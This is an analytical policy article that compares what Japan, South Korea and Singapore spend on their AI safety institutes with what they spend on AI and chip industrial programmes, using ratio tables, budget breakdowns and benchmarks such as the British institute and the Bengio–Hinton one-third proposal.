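In its latest two budgets, Japan's parliament approved about 150 times as much for METI's AI and chip programmes as for strengthening the country's AI safety institute. South Korea budgeted roughly 950 to 1,200 times as much for AI and chips in 2026 as for its institute. Singapore's ratio is between 56 and 320, and the range is wide because the government doesn't publish the institute's budget.

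Each ratio divides a safety appropriation by an industrial appropriation from the same country, and both should cover the same period and take the same form. Governments do not get back the money they give the institutes, so the industrial sum excludes loans, guarantees and share purchases wherever a government lists them separately. Lost tax revenue should in principle be included, but the amount depends on how much companies invest, so it appears below only as an example.

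### Six ratios for Japan

| Safety money | Industrial money | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| ¥0.38bn, fiscal 2024 supplementary | ¥10tn framework, yearly average over seven years (¥1,429bn) | 1 to 3,760 |
| ¥8.8bn, fiscal 2025 supplementary | the same average | 1 to 162 |
| ¥8.8bn, fiscal 2025 supplementary | METI, fiscal 2026 initial (¥1,239bn) | 1 to 141 |
| ¥8.8bn, fiscal 2025 supplementary | METI, fiscal 2025 supplementary (¥252.5bn) | 1 to 29 |
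| ¥8.8bn, fiscal 2025 supplementary | both METI budgets, without shares (¥1,341.5bn) | 1 to 152 |
| ¥9.18bn, both supplementary sums | METI's four budgets since late 2024, without shares (¥3,037.3bn) | 1 to 331 |

The first two rows differ only in the safety money, which grew 23-fold in a year. They are the weakest versions of the comparison because both use the framework, a plan that includes loan guarantees. Parliament has approved only about a third of it.

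The third row, about 0.7%, uses money that parliament approved, but from two different budgets. It leaves out the AI and chip money that METI also received in the supplementary budget that funded the institute. The supplementary budget alone gives a ratio of 1 to 29, which makes Japan look generous, while the initial budget alone gives no ratio because it has no line for the institute.

Adding the two budgets together makes more sense, as the Ministry of Finance does when it puts AI and chip support at about ¥1.5 trillion. Most of the institute's projects end in March 2027, so the combined budgets pay for roughly the same year of work. After subtracting ¥150 billion for Rapidus shares, the most defensible ratio of safety to industrial spending for 2026 is 1 to 152, or 0.66%.

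The comparison still somewhat overstates Japan's commitment to safety, because part of the ¥8.8 billion goes to the research institute AIST and the whole sum is a one-off. The last row spreads the money over two years and gives a ratio of 1 to 331, which is a better guide to Japan's commitment so far. The previous pair of budgets gives about 1 to 4,460.

That older ratio probably overstates the gap, since it omits whatever IPA paid from its operating grant. If IPA had covered 30 people at ¥15 million each, safety spending would have been ¥830 million instead of ¥380 million, and the ratio would have been about 1 to 2,040. The same correction lowers the 2026 ratio only from 152 to 145.

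Industrial spending would exceed safety spending by even more over a longer period. Invezz's *Japan strengthens AI and semiconductor push with extra budget plan* (2025) puts Japan's chip support since 2021 at about ¥5.7 trillion, about 620 times the institute's two supplementary sums, though the institute didn't exist for the first half of that period.

### A check against the Cabinet Office's tables

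Japan's Cabinet Office adds up AI spending across all ministries and sorts it by purpose. Its tables leave out most of the chip money, so they provide a separate check.

| ¥ billion | All AI measures | Developing AI | Safety or reliability | Safety share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fiscal 2025 initial | 196.9 | – | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Fiscal 2025 supplementary | 438.0 | 360.5 | 24.0 | 5.5% |
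| Fiscal 2026 initial | 502.7 | 455.9 | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| Last two together | 940.7 | 816.4 | 25.1 | 2.7% |

Safety funding probably fell between the two initial budgets, from about ¥1.3 billion to ¥1.1 billion, although the reported figure nearly doubled from ¥0.6 billion. The Cabinet Office changed how it classified research on making AI models transparent and reliable. Its fiscal 2025 table lists a ¥0.82 billion centre for this work under research, not safety. A year later, it listed about ¥0.8 billion for the same kind of work under reliability, where it makes up most of the total. Counting the centre as safety raises the fiscal 2025 figure to about ¥1.4 billion. Removing ¥0.15 billion for teaching the public digital skills, which belongs under training, leaves about ¥1.3 billion.

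The supplementary budget changes the picture again. The Cabinet Office's table for it lists six items under reliability, and only some concern the safety of AI models:

- the institute, together with safety rules for robots and other physical AI
- research on the transparency of AI models, ¥4.69 billion
- help for Southeast Asian countries with AI rules, technology and training, part of ¥8.05 billion
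- technology against false information online, part of ¥2.4 billion
- support for the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international AI principles that Japan launched, ¥0.04 billion

If the first item is the ¥8.8 billion and the two partial sums count in full, the list adds up to ¥23.98 billion, almost exactly the published total. The institute's package would then be 37% of the heading, and the package and the transparency research together would be 56%. Most of the other 44% would be for Southeast Asia and work on false information.

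Japan funded the transparency research in the same way as the institute. The Cabinet Office's summary of the fiscal 2026 requests lists ¥3.6 billion for keeping AI trustworthy, including ¥2.79 billion for this research. The initial budget provided less than a third of that, but the supplementary budget provided far more than the ministry had requested for the year. Most of the research money therefore came without any promise of renewal.

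The industrial side of the tables is just as untidy. The supplementary budget's heading for developing AI includes undersea cables, and the fiscal 2026 table lists ¥6.8 billion for research on unmanned combat vehicles under the heading for using AI, six times the total for reliability in the same budget. The Cabinet Office also leaves out projects whose AI spending it can't separate from the rest, so both sides are incomplete. The 2.7% share is therefore rough, but it shows that safety was a small part of Japan's AI spending even in its best year.

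### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's closest equivalent to METI's AI and chip budget is its funding for AI and the three megaprojects. This was about ₩10.8 trillion in 2026, judging by the growth rate reported for 2027. The safety institute had between ₩8.9 billion and ₩11.4 billion, or ₩1 for every ₩950 to ₩1,210 of industrial funding. The industrial total may include some share purchases, which the published figures don't list separately.

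The Korean figure excludes the chip tax credit. The credit on a single ₩10 trillion investment is ₩2 trillion, about 225 times the institute's budget. Including it would change the ratio of safety to industrial spending from 1:1,210 to more than 1:1,430. Adding instead the ₩28.3 trillion that the National Growth Fund had approved by late November would change the ratio to about 1:4,400, but that money is loans and investments.

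Singapore's figures for both safety and industrial spending depend on assumptions. Safety spending is put at S$2.5–10 million a year, the earlier estimate based on the Digital Trust Centre's grant. For industrial spending, the lower count of the government's announcements is S$2.8 billion, or S$560 million a year over five years. The higher count gives about S$800 million a year, with the supercomputing grant spread over its actual three years. The ratio of safety to industrial spending therefore ranges from 1 to 56 to 1 to 320. The industrial figures are announced totals, not appropriations, and five years is a guess for the chip programmes.

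| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | fiscal 2025 supplementary plus fiscal 2026 initial | 2026 | average year |
| Safety institute | ¥8.8bn | ₩8.9–11.4bn | S$2.5–10m, assumed |
| AI and chips | ¥1,341.5bn | about ₩10,800bn | S$560–800m |
| Institute to AI and chips | 1 to 152 | 1 to 950–1,210 | 1 to 56–320 |
| Institute to AI models and compute | 1 to 75–93 | 1 to 250–320 | 1 to 40–196 |
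| All identified safety money to AI models and compute | 1 to 26–33 | about 1 to 140 | 1 to 15–109 |

Japan's industrial spending, at $8.9 billion, is fairly close to South Korea's $7.7 billion, but Japan spends about $59 million on safety and South Korea only $6–8 million. The gap between the two countries' ratios therefore comes almost entirely from safety spending, and in particular from one Japanese supplementary budget. A year earlier, Japan had the worse ratio.

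Singapore's estimated ratio of safety to industrial spending spans too wide a range to rank it against Japan, but even its lowest estimate is above South Korea's highest. This is weak evidence that Singapore is more generous in funding safety, because it spends far less on industry, which raises the ratio.

### Factories need capital and testing needs people

There is no reason to expect safety and industrial spending to converge, because a chip plant costs hundreds of billions of yen whoever builds it, while a testing institute mostly pays for staff. At the ¥15 million per person assumed earlier, 100 staff would cost Japan ¥1.5 billion a year, or about 0.1% of its industrial spending. A ratio of 1 to 900 could therefore be adequate if 100 good testers were enough.

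This is the best objection to the ratio, and it is right about the level, but it doesn't show that the present safety budgets are adequate. METI itself wrote in January 2026 that the Japanese institute fell short on safety and security because its staffing and budget were weak. South Korea's six testers share five servers. Testing is also becoming more like the industrial work it is compared with, since long trials of AI agents need the same expensive chips that the industrial budgets pay for.

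The ratio would also make a bad target. A government could improve it by cancelling a factory, without making any AI system safer. The ratio for South Korea's science ministry worsened in the 2027 proposal even though safety funding rose by 36%. The ratio is more useful for noticing a shift in one country's priorities than for setting an institute's budget.

### Chip aid isn't all AI spending

Governments subsidise chips partly to protect supplies for cars, phones and weapons, and would do so even if chatbots did not exist. Japan's desire for a secure supply of car chips is therefore not a reason to expand an institute that tests AI models.

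Chip spending is hard to remove from the comparison because METI's largest line, ¥673.8 billion, covers both AI foundation models and advanced chipmaking, and METI's project sheets don't split it. The sheets also include ¥3 billion for quantum and brain-inspired computing, which is neither a chip plant nor an AI model in the usual sense.

The Cabinet Office's heading for developing AI is a better base for comparison. It totals ¥816.4 billion over the two budgets, 93 times the institute's funding. The supplementary part includes ¥153.7 billion of METI spending, of which an unspecified share is for AI and some is for chip research. Leaving out the full ¥153.7 billion lowers the multiple to 75. The commissioned model for robots alone, at ¥387.3 billion, is 44 times the institute's one-off sum.

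For South Korea, the narrower base is the science ministry's spending on AI performance and infrastructure, about ₩2,850 billion in 2026, which improves the ratio to between 1 to 250 and 1 to 320. In Singapore, the two S$1 billion AI programmes come to S$400 million a year, or S$490 million with the supercomputing grant. Using the narrower base therefore removes much of the gap in South Korea and up to half of it in Japan. The remaining industrial spending goes to the systems that the institutes are supposed to test.

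### Safety work outside the institutes

The institutes' budgets exclude AI safety work by universities, state laboratories and developers. In Japan, the reliability headings contain nearly three times as much money as the institute's package. Using them brings the narrower ratio down to between 1 to 26 and 1 to 33. In South Korea, the science ministry spent about ₩20 billion on safety and trust, more than twice the institute's budget, which makes the ratio about 1 to 140.

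Some safety work is also counted as industrial spending. Japan's supplementary table lists a method for evaluating the safety of self-driving systems under AI development, along with a communications ministry project that includes a platform for evaluating AI. If the Cabinet Office moved such projects to safety and this doubled Japan's ¥25.1 billion safety figure, safety would be about 5% of the ¥940.7 billion total. That would be a real increase, but industrial spending would still be far larger.

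This objection matters most for Singapore, because responsible AI is one of the priorities in its S$1 billion research plan. If responsible AI received between 1% and a twelfth of the plan, safety spending would be between S$4.5 million and S$27 million a year, and the ratio of safety to industrial spending would be between 1:109 and 1:15.

But money spent elsewhere can't fully replace an institute's budget, because an institute can't direct outside researchers. A professor's grant may produce an excellent paper on deception in language models, but the government may still have nobody to test a model released next month. The institute's own budget is therefore a better measure of the government's ability to test new models than the wider heading, which better reflects the country's overall effort.

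### Borrowing other countries' tests

If British testers have already shown that a model can help with a cyberattack, Singapore gains little by repeating the whole test. The institutes' network exists partly to avoid such duplication, and free software such as the British institute's Inspect lowers the cost of starting. Countries can also pool research money. According to the Cabinet Office's April paper, the British and Canadian institutes launched a fund of about ¥3 billion in July 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under human control. That is nearly eight times what Japan's institute got from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget.

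This is a good reason for a small state to have a small institute. It is less convincing for Japan and South Korea, which are large economies with their own AI industries. Nobody abroad has much reason to test the robot model that SoftBank's group is building or the models in South Korea's contest, and foreign teams are unlikely to notice when a safeguard fails in Korean.

A government that relies on other countries' test results also needs staff who can interpret them. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes ran identical tasks and got very different scores, so a government that copies a foreign score may be wrong about its own systems. And if every member of a ten-member network relied on the others, there would soon be few results to share. Singapore has the strongest grounds for saying it is too small to do its own testing, but it has used that excuse the least and helped lead all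 three joint exercises.

### Yardsticks for spending

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, makes the most ambitious proposal, calling on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

None of the three countries is close to that share. For Japan, a third of the combined development and reliability budgets would be about ¥280 billion, 11 times the current reliability budget. For South Korea's science ministry, a third would be about ₩960 billion, 48 times its 2026 safety spending. The Japanese sum would pay nearly 19,000 people ¥15 million each. The proposal also covers research grants and computing time, but Japan has far too few specialists to spend that much well at short notice.

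The target also fits these budgets badly, because they cover supercomputers and cables as well as research. It fits Singapore's research plan better. A third of S$200 million a year would be S$67 million, compared with the S$2–17 million assumed above for responsible AI.

Japan has chosen a different target, the size of the British institute. This target is based on capacity, so it has the advantage of not changing with each new chip subsidy. The Japanese government puts the British institute's initial funding at about ¥2.9 billion a year, while the South Korean lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon cites a budget of about ¥13 billion. Matching the institute would take only 0.2% to 1% of Japan's industrial sum. Japan's ¥8.8 billion already falls within that range, so its main problem is that it has promised the money only once.

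Britain's institute may be too large a model for some countries. According to a Cabinet Office chart, government investment in AI from 2019 to 2023 was $26 billion in Britain and $10 billion each in Japan and South Korea. If institutes were scaled in proportion, 200 British staff would correspond to 77 in Tokyo or Seoul. The chart's figures come from AIPRM, a software company, and deserve some caution. A better argument against scaling down in this way is that testing a new AI model takes about as much work in a country with a small AI budget as in one with a large budget.

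The fiscal 2027 budget should be easier to judge than earlier ones, because the Ministry of Finance has told ministries to put lasting measures in the initial budget. The Star reports that METI wants ¥2 trillion for AI, chips and robots. The institute would need about ¥13 billion to keep the 2026 ratio of 1 to 152, assuming none of the ¥2 trillion is for buying shares.

One possible source of money for the institute is a new ¥100.9 billion line in the Cabinet Office's request, mainly for AI specialised in particular industries. The line includes safety and risk evaluation of powerful AI and shared data systems, but the request gives no separate amount for either. The institute would need 13% of the line to keep pace. The request would also raise the budget for administering AI policy from ¥91 million to ¥449 million, but that has to cover investigations under the AI law, a review of the law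 and preparations for an AI summit.
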